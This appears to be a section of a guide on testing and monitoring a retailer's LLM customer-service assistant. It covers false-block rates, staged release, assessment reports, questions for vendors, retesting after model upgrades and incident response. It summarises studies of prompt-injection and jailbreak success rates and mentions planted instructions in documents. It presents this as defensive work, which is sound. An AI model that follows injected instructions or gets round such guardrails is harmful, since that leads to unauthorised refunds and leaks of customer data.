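A handover takes staff time, but the customer can still get help. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that directs people to other help, such as a telephone line to a specialist team, when they show signs of vulnerability. The same system blocks messages that aren't in English, which could turn away honest customers who need help. The retailer should therefore measure false blocks separately for customers who write in other languages.

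*CivicShield* (2026) estimates that a seven-layer defence for government chatbots would refuse 7.8% of legitimate queries. This figure comes from a model of the layers, not from live use. The paper proposes redirecting some of the affected users to another service instead of refusing them. Redirection lowers the cost of a false block, which justifies a lower threshold. If it cut the cost from $5 to $1, the threshold for a $60 refund would fall from 7.7% to 1.6%.

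Handing every doubtful request to a person would defeat the assistant's purpose. When Anthropic's coding agent is blocked, it first looks for a safer way to do the task, and it asks the user to take over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The retailer could set a similar rule, which would also limit an attacker's retries.

Some functions, such as changing the email address on an account, are best left out, even though customers then need another way to do them.

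### Releasing in stages

The retailer should write its release conditions before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to adjust the conditions. It might require that no test produces a payment outside the policy, that no answer contains another customer's planted details, and that the false-block rate is below 0.1%. Cisco's rules for holding a release can supplement these conditions.

A failed condition need not stop the whole launch. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends stricter release rules for tools that can do serious damage than for assistants that only read data. If the refund tool fails the test, the retailer can launch the assistant for questions about orders and add the tool later.

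A guardrail can first run in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic but blocks nothing. Staff can review what it would have blocked without inconveniencing anyone. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% figure this way over a month. But staff can't learn from shadow mode how attackers would adapt to being blocked, and it offers no protection while it runs.

In the next stage, the retailer might switch the guardrail on for 1% of customers. At 10,000 exchanges a month, it would expect about 38 false blocks if the rate were 0.38% and five if it were 0.05%, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart.

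### What the assessment report should state

Results from different tests are hard to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier version of the benchmark. According to the paper, this difference should not be read as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed. A usable report therefore specifies all four. The entries below are invented.

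| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Full version name, host, test dates; medium reasoning effort |
| Application | System prompt version 14; order lookup and refund tool; documents as of 1 November |
| Guardrails | Payment rule version 3; output classifier version 2.1 with a threshold of 0.9 |
| Range tested | Prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens; up to ten customer messages |
| Attempts allowed | Three conversations for each outcome and strategy; the attacker sees blocks and adapts |
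| Judge | Payment ledger for refunds; a model for answers, with people checking 300 verdicts |
| Unauthorised refunds | 0 of 50 outcomes reached; upper limit about 6% |
| Harmful answers | 4 of 50 outcomes reached (8%); 95% interval 2% to 19% |
| False blocks | 2 of 3,000 harmless exchanges (0.07%); 95% interval 0.01% to 0.24% |
| Known gaps | No images; no languages other than English |

The report should give each attack result with the retailer's guardrails on and off. In this example, it should also list the false-block condition as still unproven, because the measured rate of 0.07% is below the 0.1% limit but the interval extends well above that limit.

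### Questions for vendors

A buyer can ask a model provider:

- Can we stay on one exact version, and how much notice will we get before it is withdrawn?
- Which of your own filters check our requests, and does the API identify their refusals?
- What are the attack success rates by strategy, prompt length and reasoning setting?
- How do attacks typed by a user compare with attacks that arrive through tools?

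The answers to the last question can differ sharply. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injections but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

For a guardrail vendor, these questions add to the earlier four about block rates:

- Where did the harmless exchanges in your tests come from, and who labelled them?
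- What happens to text that is too long, and to all traffic if your service goes down?
- How long do the slowest 1% of checks take at our volume?
- Can we try a new version in shadow mode and return to the old one at once?
- Which customer messages do you store, and for how long?

### When to test again

A model upgrade can weaken a system even if the business changes nothing else.

Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer's agent that resisted 94% of prompt injections with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 71% after the move to GPT-4.1. Zang attributes the drop to the newer model following instructions more literally, including injected ones.

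SplxAI, which also ran the GPT-5 test described earlier, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic or allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old system prompt didn't help. A prompt written from scratch did better but took four to five hours of work, according to CyberScoop. Both tests come from AI security companies, and both models are now old.

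More recently, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found Claude Fable 5.1 more vulnerable to jailbreaks than Fable 5. The success rate of simple persuasion rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while that of automated searches on child-safety subjects fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Franco used a different attacking model to test Fable 5.1, and therefore considers the direction of the overall change more reliable than its size.

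Providers also update deployed products themselves. OpenAI gave the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas a newly trained model and stronger safeguards after discovering a new class of prompt injections. Such an update should help, but earlier tests were run on a system that is no longer in use.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security events and testing new documents for planted text and permission errors. For the retailer, the main triggers are:

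| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or host | All tests, with guardrails on and off |
| Different reasoning setting | Long prompts and multi-turn attacks |
| New system prompt | Forbidden and harmless requests in every category |
| New tool | Tests of its permissions, and injections that try to trigger it |
| New document source | The marked-instruction trace and access checks |
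| Longer context window or message limit | The length sweep and the guardrail tests at the new lengths |
| New guardrail version or threshold | Harmless traffic and adaptive attacks |

Between full tests, the retailer can rerun a fixed set of requests after every small change. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of requests whose outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer or from a handover to an authorised payment. If 30 of 1,000 outcomes change, staff inspect those 30, since some may be improvements. Running the set twice on the old version beforehand shows how many outcomes change by chance. The count doesn't include answers that have become dangerous but are still answers, so a judge also has to check the content.

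### Monitoring and incidents

After launch, the retailer can track how often the guardrails block, but Pal and colleagues caution that block rates are not error rates. A sudden rise could come from an attack, a faulty update or a new product that customers describe in unfamiliar words. People have to review a sample of the exchanges to find the cause.

Random samples are a poor way to find missed attacks. In the worked example, 300 attacks get through among almost a million exchanges. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 74% of the time, and the retailer would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. It can look in better places:

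- compare every refund with the order and the policy each night
- plant an invented customer in the live records and raise an alarm if any answer contains that customer's details
- review accounts with repeated blocks or many restarted conversations

Suppose the nightly check finds 40 refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Staff first switch off the refund tool and leave the rest of the assistant running. If a recent update caused the problem, they restore the previous version. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several guardrail versions side by side so that staff can switch back immediately. Staff then search the logs for other uses of the same technique and remove any planted documents and any memories that came from them.

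The retailer then adds the attack to its fixed set of tests. Pal and colleagues keep the examples that prompted a fix separate from those used to test it, because a guardrail can block one wording of an attack after a fix and still miss another. The retailer should test its fix on new versions of the attack before it switches refunds back on.

This work depends on logs that record each tool call and the versions of the model, prompt and guardrails in use. Logs of full conversations also contain personal data that someone could steal. Uber leaves message text out of its routine metrics and keeps only a restricted, redacted sample for a limited time. The retailer could keep payment and tool records longer than the conversations, though investigators of an old case might then be able to tell what happened but not how the attacker did it.
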